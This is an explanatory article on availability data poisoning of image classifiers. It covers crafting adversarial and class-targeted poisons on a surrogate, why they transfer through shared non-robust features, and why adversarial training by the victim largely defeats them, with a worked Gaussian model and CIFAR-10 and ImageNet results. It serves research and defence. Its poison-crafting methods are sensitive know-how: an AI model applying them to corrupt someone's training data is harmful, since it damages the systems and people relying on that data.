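# How adversarial training of the surrogate or the victim changes which data poisons transfer

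## Poisoner, surrogate, victim and the two kinds of feature

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model learns to behave badly. An availability poison lowers the model's overall accuracy. The poisoner makes small changes to correctly labelled training examples, usually images, and a classifier trained on them then fails on ordinary test images. The poisoner seldom has access to the victim, the model that will be trained on the altered data. They compute the changes on their own model, the surrogate, and rely on those changes to harm the victim too.

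Either model may have gone through adversarial training, in which a model trains at every step on the worst small perturbation of each example. A model trained this way is robust, meaning that small perturbations rarely change its answer. It also relies on different patterns in the data than a model with standard training, and a poison that alters patterns the victim doesn't use does little harm. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments on this interaction from 2021 to 2024, using small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 low-resolution training images in ten classes.

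### The threat model

In the setting described by Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, the poisoner may perturb the victim's training inputs but does not know the victim's architecture, initialization or training routine. The victim trains a new model from scratch on the perturbed data, and the poisoner tries to make that model's accuracy on clean data as low as possible. An ℓ∞ bound prevents the poisoner from changing any colour value of any pixel by more than the poison radius ε_p, usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use.

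In most experiments the poisoner perturbs the entire training set. That is a lot of power for an intruder to have, but it suits a company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting scrapers train on them, which is the use Fowl and colleagues have in mind. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, instead consider a practitioner who gathers data from untrusted sources. They point out that checking labels doesn't help, because the labels are correct, and that discarding suspicious examples leaves nothing to train on if the poisoner has perturbed them all. The protective version of the problem is called unlearnable examples or unlearnable data. It differs from availability poisoning mainly in intent, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*.

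### Why the poisoner needs a surrogate

Write F(x; θ) for a classifier with parameters θ, L for its loss, and δᵢ for the perturbation of training example i. The poisoner would like to solve a two-level problem:

maximize over δ: E[ L(F(x; θ(δ)), y) ], averaged over clean data (x, y)

subject to: θ(δ) minimizes Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), and ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε_p for every i

The constraint describes the victim's training, and the objective describes its failure afterwards. For simple models such as support vector machines, the poisoner can solve the inner problem exactly. For a deep network, a single gradient step on δ requires running the victim's whole training procedure and differentiating through all of it. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable, and note that the shortcut of following only a few steps of training had already proved ineffective against deep networks. If the victim trains adversarially,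 the problem gains a third level, because the inner minimization contains a maximization.

With a surrogate, the poisoner can avoid solving the nested problem. In the simplest scheme, the poisoner trains one model on clean data, freezes it, and perturbs the data to raise the model's loss. The perturbed data, released under their original labels, are called adversarial poisons. Another scheme lowers the loss instead, which gives error-minimizing noise, and often alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the noise. *Learning to Confuse* (2019), by Feng, Cai and Zhou, takes on the two-level problem by training an auto-encoder to produce the perturbations. Tao and colleagues found that this attack took about 7,400 minutes on CIFAR-10, or just over five days. Perturbations from a fixed surrogate took under 40 minutes, including the time to train the surrogate. Of the 38 protective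 methods that Li and colleagues tabulate, 34 depend on a surrogate.

The drawback is that the poisoner now optimizes against the surrogate instead of the victim. Optimizing the surrogate's loss doesn't guarantee an effect on the victim, so the method depends on what the two models have in common.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Poisoners and defenders use the same tool to find perturbations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at the image or at a random point near it and repeats one update:

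x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the same step α, and the projection Π clips any pixel that has moved further than the radius from its original value. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss when used for an attack. Reversing the sign makes it decrease the loss, which is how a poisoner makes error-minimizing noise. Fowl and colleagues run 250 steps per poison.

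Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put PGD inside the training loop. Their objective is

minimize over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Each training step approximates the inner maximization by running PGD on a batch of examples against the current model, then takes a step on the outer minimization by updating θ on the perturbed batch. How well this works depends on the inner search, which isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for a deep network. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended in places far apart but at very similar loss values, which suggests that gradient methods are unlikely to find anything much worse. Rare, much worse perturbations that these methods miss may still exist.

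Adversarial training and training on adversarial poisons both use adversarial examples, but they differ, as Fowl and colleagues explain, in whether the perturbations are updated. Adversarial training recomputes the perturbations against the model as it changes, so the model must give the right label everywhere within the radius. A victim with standard training sees each poisoned image with one fixed perturbation and can use that perturbation to predict the label.

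### Robust and non-robust features

What surrogate and victim share, on the leading account, is a set of features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. For labels y = ±1 they then distinguish:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ, so that it correlates with the label.
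- It is γ-robustly useful, for γ > 0, if E[ inf over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where δ ranges over the allowed perturbations. The correlation then survives the worst of them.
- It is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An adversary can reverse its correlation with the label.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation radius. The same feature can be robust at 2/255 and non-robust at 8/255, so changing a model's training radius changes which features it can safely use.

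Standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because any correlation with the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the distinction describes real images by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained model represented it the same way as the original. The new set kept the features that the robust model used and, as far as possible, made all others uninformative. A new model given only standard training on this set reached good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they built the set using a standard model instead of the robust one, the model trained on it had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the first model's robustness had come from its training data.

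The definitions are looser than the intuition behind them, because they would count a mixture of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one as non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. They also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature.

Two models trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that manipulates those features in one model will also manipulate them in the other. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models at test time. By the same reasoning, a poisoner has reason to expect that poisons crafted on a surrogate will also work on the victim, provided that the victim learns those features.

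### A Gaussian model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced a small statistical model in which all of this can be calculated. The version below comes from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and given the label the d + 1 coordinates of the input are independent:

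x₁ ~ N(y, σ²), and each of the other d coordinates ~ N(ηy, σ²), with 0 < η ≪ 1

The first coordinate is a strong feature. Each of the others is nearly useless alone, but there are many of them. The class y = +1 has mean vector μ = (1, η, …, η).

With η = 0.05, d = 1200 and σ = 1, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.71, as Ilyas and colleagues define it. A single weak feature has only 0.05, but the average of all 1200 weak features, scaled in the same way, has 0.87. If an adversary then moves every coordinate by up to 2η = 0.1 against the label, the strong feature's usefulness falls slightly, to 0.64. The usefulness of the weak features' average falls to −0.87, because their means move from η to −η and they now indicate the wrong class as reliably as they indicated the correct class before.

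The best linear classifier for a given training radius ε follows in a few lines. A classifier sign(w·x) is correct when y(w·x) is positive. On clean data this quantity is Gaussian, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The worst perturbation moves each coordinate by ε against its weight and so lowers the quantity by ε Σ|wᵢ|. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

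robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

All the means are positive here, so a negative weight can only hurt, and the numerator becomes Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − ε). A coordinate with μᵢ ≤ ε adds nothing to this sum, or subtracts from it, while any weight on it enlarges the denominator; its best weight is zero. For the remaining coordinates the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the maximum at weights proportional to μᵢ − ε. Allowing for means of either sign, the rule is

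wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

Each weight is the feature's mean, shrunk toward zero by the training radius and set to zero if it would cross. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding, and Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive it for ℓ∞ perturbations of two Gaussian classes. At ε = 0 it returns w = μ, the standard classifier. With the numbers above, ‖μ‖₂ = √(1 + 1200 × 0.0025) = 2, so the standard classifier has a natural accuracy of Φ(2), about 97.7%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets Φ(1), about 84.1%. Intermediate radii fall between the two:

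| Training radius ε | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 97.7% | 14.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 97.4% | 26.0% |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 93.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 84.1% | 81.6% |

Once ε reaches η, the classifier no longer uses the weak features. Increasing ε further changes no decisions while it stays below 1, because this only rescales the one remaining weight and doesn't affect the sign of the output. At ε = 0.04, the weak features have weights of only 0.01, but they still add almost ten points of natural accuracy because there are 1200 of them.

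Something similar happens with real data, at least in an easy case. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels below a certain level of correlation.

The rule describes the best linear classifier under 0–1 loss with unlimited data, and deep networks meet none of these conditions. The clean removal of weak features also depends on the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the adversary move every coordinate by ε at once. If the adversary has an ℓ2 budget instead, the penalty in the numerator becomes ε‖w‖₂, which cancels with the denominator and leaves the best direction for w unchanged. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for two equally common classes, the standard classifier is then also the most robust one.

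Theorists still use Gaussian models of this kind. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies the one-dimensional shrinkage argument to a relaxed notion of robustness that ignores a small share of perturbations. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) computes the exact robust errors of linear classifiers when perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm.

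### Four pairings

The surrogate's training determines which features the poison alters, and the victim's training determines which features matter. In the Gaussian model both follow from the shrinkage rule, with the surrogate radius ε_s for one model and the victim radius ε_v for the other. That gives four pairings:

- Standard surrogate, standard victim: both models use the non-robust features, which are the easiest to reverse within ε_p.
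- Standard surrogate, robust victim: the poison still works largely through non-robust features, but a victim with a large enough ε_v gives them little or no weight.
- Robust surrogate, standard victim: the poison acts on robust features, which resist small changes, and the victim can still learn from non-robust features that the poison has left alone.
- Robust surrogate, robust victim: the two models use similar features again, and the difficulty is to change those features enough within ε_p.

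Standard training is adversarial training at radius zero, so these pairings are the extremes of a continuous range, and intermediate radii can have unexpected effects. For example, a Gaussian surrogate with ε_s just below η gives each weak feature a tiny positive weight. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still moves every weak feature by the full ε_p, as it would on a standard surrogate.

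## Adversarial examples as training data for a standard victim

When the surrogate and the victim both have standard training, a victim trained on the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues learns to classify the poisoned images correctly but gets almost every clean test image wrong.

### Untargeted and class-targeted attacks

Write θ* for the parameters of the frozen surrogate. The untargeted attack raises the surrogate's loss on the true label:

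maximize over δ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε_p for every i

Any wrong answer from the surrogate will do. The class-targeted attack fixes the wrong answer in advance, using a permutation g that sends every class to a different one:

minimize over δ: Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε_p for every i

Since θ* does not change with δ, the poisoner can optimize the perturbation for each image separately and process a large dataset in batches.

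Fowl and colleagues give class i the target class i + 3, wrapping round at the end. In CIFAR-10's usual order, this pushes aeroplanes toward cats, cats toward frogs and frogs toward trucks. A poisoned aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane to a person, and its label is still correct. Because g is a permutation, each class is the target for exactly one other class. If the poisoner pushed all ten classes toward "cat", cat features would appear under every label and would not help to predict any of them.

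### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Training on class-targeted adversarial examples lowers the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim (a small convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. A victim that had learned nothing would score about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. Because this victim scores lower, it must have learned something about the classes and attached it to the wrong labels.

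Fowl and colleagues tested poisons on every pairing of five surrogate and five victim architectures, and the poisons transferred to victims whose architecture differed from the surrogate's.

These accuracies come from the end of training, and the victim is more accurate earlier on. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) recreated the class-targeted poison and trained a ResNet-18 victim on it for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. The victim's accuracy peaked at 57.3% and ended at 8.15%, and stopping at epoch 8 would have made the poison seven times less effective. Apparently the victim learns much of the images' real content before the perturbations dominate its training.

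On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the choice of objective matters much more. Class targeting cuts the victim's accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted attack cuts it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues also found the untargeted attack unstable from run to run and reported the better runs, so the 36.63% figure probably overstates how well it usually works.

Consistency probably explains the gap. An untargeted attack might push one photograph of a terrier toward another breed of dog, the next toward a cat and a third toward a rug. The features of any one class then appear in small amounts under many labels, so the victim has no single wrong label to connect them with. Under a fixed permutation, every terrier gets features of the same class, so all of them strengthen the same false association. With only ten classes, an untargeted attack has fewer classes to push an image toward,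 so its perturbations are probably more consistent even without a fixed permutation.

### What the victim learns from a poisoned image

Fowl and colleagues explain the damage in terms of non-robust features. For the poisoned aeroplanes, the argument runs as follows:

- PGD adds patterns to each aeroplane that the surrogate uses to recognize cats, and these patterns also occur in clean photographs of cats.
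- The patterns appear across the images labelled "aeroplane", so the victim learns to treat them as evidence for that label.
- A clean photograph of a cat contains the same patterns, and the victim classifies it as an aeroplane.

Each step is easy to calculate in the Gaussian model with one strong feature and 1,200 weak ones. The model has two classes, so each example has only one wrong label and the two attacks coincide. A standard surrogate gives every feature a positive weight, so with ε_p = 0.1 the attack moves every coordinate by 0.1 against the label. The strong feature's mean drops from 1 to 0.9, and each weak feature's mean flips from 0.05 to −0.05.

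The best weights for a standard victim are the means of its training data, which are now 0.9 for the strong feature and −0.05 for each weak one. This victim classifies 97.5% of the poisoned examples correctly. On clean data the weak features have their old means back, and the victim's average score for the correct class is

0.9 × 1 − 1200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.9 − 3 = −2.1

Dividing by the length of the weight vector, 1.95, gives an accuracy of Φ(−1.08), or about 14%, compared with 97.7% for the clean-trained classifier. Random noise of the same size has no comparable effect, because moving each coordinate of each example up or down by 0.1 at random leaves the class means and the victim's best weights unchanged.

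Real networks behave in the same way. Fowl and colleagues found that random noise did little harm, so the damage depends on the direction of the perturbations, not just their size. They also tested trained victims on the clean originals of their poisoned training images. The victims misclassified the originals despite having fitted the poisoned versions, which means they had relied on the perturbations even for images whose content they had seen many times.

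As predicted, the victims' errors on clean test images also match the class changes that the attack produced in the surrogate. Standard models can make such mistakes without poisoning. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models outperform standard ones and attributes the standard models' errors to misleading non-robust features.

To check that the perturbations carry usable information about the target classes, Fowl and colleagues relabelled each poisoned image with the surrogate's prediction for it. Images that look like aeroplanes to a person were then labelled "cat", and those that look like cats were labelled "frog". A new model trained on this set still reached 75–79% accuracy on clean, correctly labelled test images.

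For a class-targeted poison, this result and the pattern of confusions are nearly the same finding, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. If the attack fools the surrogate on every image, relabelling only renames the classes according to g. A model that calls clean cats "cat" after training on the relabelled set would have called them "aeroplane" after training on the original poison. With untargeted poisons, the surrogate's predictions differ from image to image, so relabelling tests something new.

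In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues trained a classifier without any photographs of cats, so it could learn cat features only from perturbations on other images. It still recognized clean photographs of cats.

### Training on mislabelled images

Two years earlier, Ilyas and colleagues had run a relabelling experiment to find out whether a classifier could learn anything about clean images from non-robust features alone. They perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to a target class t, then changed its label to t. In one version they drew t at random for each image, and in the other they chose it from the original class by a fixed rule, as in a class-targeted poison. They then gave new models standard training on these sets and tested them on clean images with correct labels.

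The results on CIFAR-10 have held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions:

| Training set made from CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues | Clean accuracy, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed toward a random class, relabelled | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed toward a fixed wrong class, relabelled | 43.7% | 33.4% |

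On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the accuracies were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

The version with fixed targets has the lowest accuracy but gives the more convincing evidence, because small perturbations can also introduce robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which a perturbation can change by only 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it by 0.1 toward the new label, and a model can learn from that weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leaks account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random version.

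With fixed targets, a perturbation of 0.1 cannot flip a robust feature with a value of +1 or −1. The feature still indicates the original class, so a model that learns from it will associate it with the wrong label and do badly on clean images. Any accuracy on the true labels must come from features that the perturbation flipped.

The effect also occurs in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target version on five medical image datasets, with perturbations of at most 4/255, and all five models scored well above chance. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, training on the perturbed and relabelled images gave 59.24% balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies), compared with 88.55% for the original data and 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays,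 it gave 81.62%. Because the targets were random, some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust features.

Before Fowl and colleagues built their attack, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, described how to turn these experiments into a poison by shifting the labels. If the classes are numbered, a model can be trained on images of each class Y that are perturbed toward class Y + 1 and labeled Y + 1. Suppose this model learns to predict the true class of clean images. Subtracting one from every training label gives the training images their correct labels again, but a model trained with those labels predicts Y − 1 for clean images of class Y. Using the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured, Nakkiran concluded that a poisoner could make a victim give the shifted answer that often, calling cats birds and dogs deer.

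By the same algebra, robust and non-robust features compete in a poisoned dataset because both predict the training label. A poisoned aeroplane has the shape of an aeroplane, which will still indicate an aeroplane at test time, and the fine patterns of a cat, which won't. The poisoner needs the victim to rely mainly on the patterns. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, models trained on the fixed-target set relied more on the non-robust features than on the robust ones, but Nakkiran's measurements show that the balance depends on the attack.

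### Adversarial examples without features

Nakkiran objected that adversarial examples need not involve useful features at all. Some are bugs, meaning accidents of one particular trained model. To construct them, Nakkiran modified PGD so that it would fool one ResNet-18, f, without affecting ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same data from different random starting points. At each step the attack lowers

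L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true one. The other ten models act as a filter. If a perturbation adds features of the target class that all the models use, it raises the second term, and the attack avoids it.

The resulting images fooled f almost every time but hardly ever fooled a newly trained model. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation, at radius 8/255. The last two columns below give results for new models trained on the relabelled images.

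| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new model | Predicts true class Y of clean images | Predicts shifted class Y + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, non-transferring | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A model trained on the non-transferring examples ignored the perturbations and learned the mapping a person would see, in which each class has the next class's label. Crawford and colleagues obtained a similar result with an ensemble of four other models, where training on non-transferring examples gave 7.8% accuracy with fixed targets and 11.3% with random ones.

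After the labels are shifted back, the last column gives the clean accuracy of a victim trained on these images as poisons. The non-transferring perturbations would leave the victim at 75.9%, while ordinary 10-step PGD would leave it at 40.4%. A poisoner who exploits flaws in the surrogate that other models don't share therefore does little damage to the victim, even if the attack fools the surrogate completely.

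Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% are mislabeled. A linear classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this task. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorized the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust model, so overfitting had caused the weakness.

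Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to rule out causes other than non-robust features. Both sides also agree that standard PGD tends to find features. The practical question for poisoning is how often PGD finds bugs instead.

Crawford and colleagues measured this for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each successful adversarial example, they compared an ensemble's output on the original image with its output on the perturbed one, and divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation has changed the image as thoroughly, for models of this kind, as replacing it with an image from the target class. A value near 0 means that the attack has exploited a bug in one model. The share of adversarial examples with a value below 0.10 fell quickly as the radius grew:

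| Attack radius | Share of successful adversarial examples below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the radius that most poisoners use, almost every ordinary PGD example manipulates features that independently trained models share. A poisoner restricted to 1/255 or 2/255 would have to worry about bugs. The measure assumes that agreement between models is a sign of features, and Crawford and colleagues found independent support for this assumption. After random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples at radius 16/255 kept their target label, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones reverted to the original class. Victims commonly apply such changes during training, which would give a bug-based poison a further disadvantage.

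### Other explanations of the damage

Victims fall below chance on clean images, their confusions follow the attack's targets, and relabelling restores most of their accuracy. These results are hard to explain without features of another class. One simpler explanation is that adversarial examples may lie off the data manifold, the thin region of image space that natural images occupy, so a victim trained on them learns nothing relevant to clean images. This would explain a loss of accuracy, but it would predict performance near chance, because patterns unrelated to the classes of natural images should not produce any particular error on them. Engstrom and colleagues make a similar argument about relabelled data: if the attack exploited a direction that means nothing in natural images, a new model could learn to use that direction but would not generalize to the clean test set.

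Alternatively, the perturbation might serve only as a tag for the label, which the victim learns instead of the image's content. Such poisons exist. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made a pattern for each class by giving each of four image regions a random colour shift of at most 8/255 per channel, then added it to every image of that class. They used no surrogate, and the pattern could not have contained features of another class. The victim's accuracy fell to 11.45%, close to chance, as expected when the tags are absent at test time. Noise drawn separately for each image can't act as a tag because it has no connection with the label. Tagging may well contribute to the strength of adversarial poisons, but it doesn't by itself explain why the victim classifies clean cats as aeroplanes in particular.

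*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) proposed that the relabelled datasets reveal the original model's decision boundary, the surface in image space that separates its answers. On this view, the new model copies the old one (distillation), and the perturbations are not essential. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images that the model had labelled incorrectly, with their wrong labels and no perturbations. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set.

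In a stranger version, Wallace trained a model to recognize handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new model trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels reached 91.04% accuracy on digits.

These experiments show that a model can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations, because a trained model's errors contain information about what it learned. The same explanation applies to class-targeted poisons, even though their labels are correct. If the attack has fooled the surrogate on every image, each label is the surrogate's prediction with the classes renamed, so the victim learns to imitate the surrogate under that renaming.

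Nakkiran's dataset is hard to explain as distillation. The attacked model assigned the target label to 98.6% of the non-transferring examples, so their labels agreed with its decision boundary almost as well as those of ordinary PGD examples. Yet a new model trained on them didn't recover the original model's behaviour on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these experiments transfer features between models. In their example, a mediocre model that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a new model can learn from this image that green suggests a frog, which is often true. They also point out that their own results hold when the new model has a different architecture, so it cannot just be recovering the old one's weights. Distillation and the feature account are then mostly two descriptions of one process, but the feature account has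 the advantage of predicting when the process will fail.

### Transfer between models and strength as a poison

If poisons transfer because models share features, surrogates whose adversarial examples fool other models at test time should also make good poisons. Ilyas and colleagues tested a related prediction. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset made with a ResNet-50, and separately measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled standard models of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the dataset were also the easiest to fool. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted Nakkiran's non-transferring dataset alongside these results, it fell on the same trend line.

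The comparisons in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues agree only in part. They measured how often each attack's images fooled four architectures trained on clean data, then trained a ResNet-18 on the same images as poisons:

| Attack | Average transfer to clean-trained models | Victim's peak accuracy | Victim's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
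| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Recolouring, warping and pixel changes combined | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |

Among the PGD attacks, the one that barely transfers makes a poor poison. (The 10-step and 100-step attacks used a ResNet-50 surrogate and the 250-step attack a ResNet-18, so the number of steps isn't the only difference.) But the combined attack in the last row transfers as well as the strongest PGD attack and still leaves the victim with 80% accuracy. A new model trained on images that fool a clean-trained model can still be mostly accurate, because it can learn from the images' unaltered content instead.

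A strong poison must therefore contain patterns that the victim learns more easily than the objects in the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 25 poisons of various kinds and found that those on which the training loss fell fastest also had the lowest peak test accuracy. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with robust and non-robust features competing in the poisoned data.

Which features a victim learns easily also depends on its training objective. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed Ilyas and colleagues in building datasets of robust and non-robust features from supervised models, and used them to train both supervised models and models that learn without labels. They fitted a linear classifier to each model's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original images. On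 Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust dataset kept 64.5% of the original accuracy under supervised training. Under contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, it kept only 7.4%, while the robust dataset kept 77.5%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between models trained in these different ways. The non-robust features that let a poison transfer from one standard classifier to another thus seem to be useful mainly in supervised learning, so a poisoner with a supervised surrogate has little reason to expect the same success against a victim that first learns its representation without labels.

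## Why adversarial training by the victim removes these poisons

A victim with standard training can use any pattern that predicts the label, including one a poisoner added. Adversarial training makes most of those patterns useless. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a class-targeted adversarial poison of CIFAR-10. It reached 15.70% accuracy on clean test images with standard training and 84.18% with adversarial training. Adversarial training on clean data gives 85.18%, so the poison lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point.

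### A bound on the victim's clean error

*Better Safe Than Sorry* supports this result with a theorem. Write x for a clean example, x̂ for its poisoned version, and f for any classifier. The victim cares about its natural risk on clean data but can only measure losses on poisoned data:

natural risk on clean data = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

adversarial risk on poisoned data = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x̂ + δ), y) ]

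Theorem 1 states that if the poisoner moved no example by more than ε and left the labels alone, the natural risk on clean data is at most the adversarial risk on poisoned data. The proof is short:

1. The poisoned image x̂ is within ε of the clean image x. Distance is symmetric, so x is also within ε of x̂.
2. The clean image is therefore one of the points over which the adversarial risk takes its maximum. A maximum is at least as large as the value at any single point, so L(f(x), y) ≤ max L(f(x̂ + δ), y).
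3. This holds for every example, so it also holds on average.

Tao and colleagues state the theorem for whole distributions. They measure the distance between the clean and poisoned distributions as the furthest any example has to move to turn one into the other (the ∞-Wasserstein distance), and their proof uses the same symmetry.

The theorem holds for any architecture, norm or poisoning method. The victim only needs to know how far the poisoner could have moved each image. Fowl and colleagues point out that the clean originals a standard victim misclassifies are adversarial examples for it. Adversarial training searches for such examples near each poisoned image and trains the model to classify them correctly.

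If the victim's radius ε_v is smaller than the poison radius ε_p, the clean image may lie outside the region that the victim searches, and the bound no longer applies. If ε_v is larger, the bound still holds but is looser. The theorem guarantees that the clean error is no higher than the adversarial risk, but that risk may itself be high.

### What the victim learns instead

The Gaussian model shows which features the victim uses after adversarial training. As before, it has one strong feature with mean 1 and 1,200 weak features with mean η = 0.05, all with σ = 1. Tao and colleagues analyse two poisons of radius 2η = 0.1 that change only the weak features. One moves the weak features' means against the label, from η to −η, as an adversarial poison does. The other moves them toward the label, from η to 3η, as error-minimizing noise does.

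Under the first poison, a standard victim gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of −η. Its accuracy on clean data is

Φ( (1 − dη²) / √(1 + dη²) ) = Φ( (1 − 3) / 2 ) = Φ(−1), or about 15.9%

A victim that trains at radius 2η shrinks every weight toward zero by 0.1. The weak features' poisoned means have magnitude 0.05, so their weights become zero. The victim then uses only the strong feature, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(1), or about 84.1%. The bound is close to this figure. The same classifier has a robust accuracy of Φ(0.9), or 81.6%, on the poisoned data, so its clean accuracy must be at least 81.6%.

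The second poison makes a standard victim rely too much on the weak features, giving them weights of 3η instead of η. Adversarial training at radius 2η subtracts the 2η that the poisoner added, so the victim keeps the weak features at their correct weight of η.

The shrinkage rule gives the victim's clean accuracy at other radii too:

| Victim radius ε_v | Clean training data | Weak features moved to −η | Weak features moved to 3η |
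|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 97.7% | 15.9% | 97.1% |
| 0.02 | 97.4% | 28.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.04 | 93.7% | 63.8% | 97.3% |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.3% |
| 0.10 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.15 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The poison that moves features against the label loses its effect at ε_v = 0.05, half the radius that the theorem requires. This poison uses much of its budget to cancel each feature's natural correlation with the label, so only the remainder, ε_p − η, misleads the victim. A victim that trains at ε_v = 0.10 does better on data with strengthened weak features than on clean data, because the strengthening offsets the shrinkage from adversarial training.

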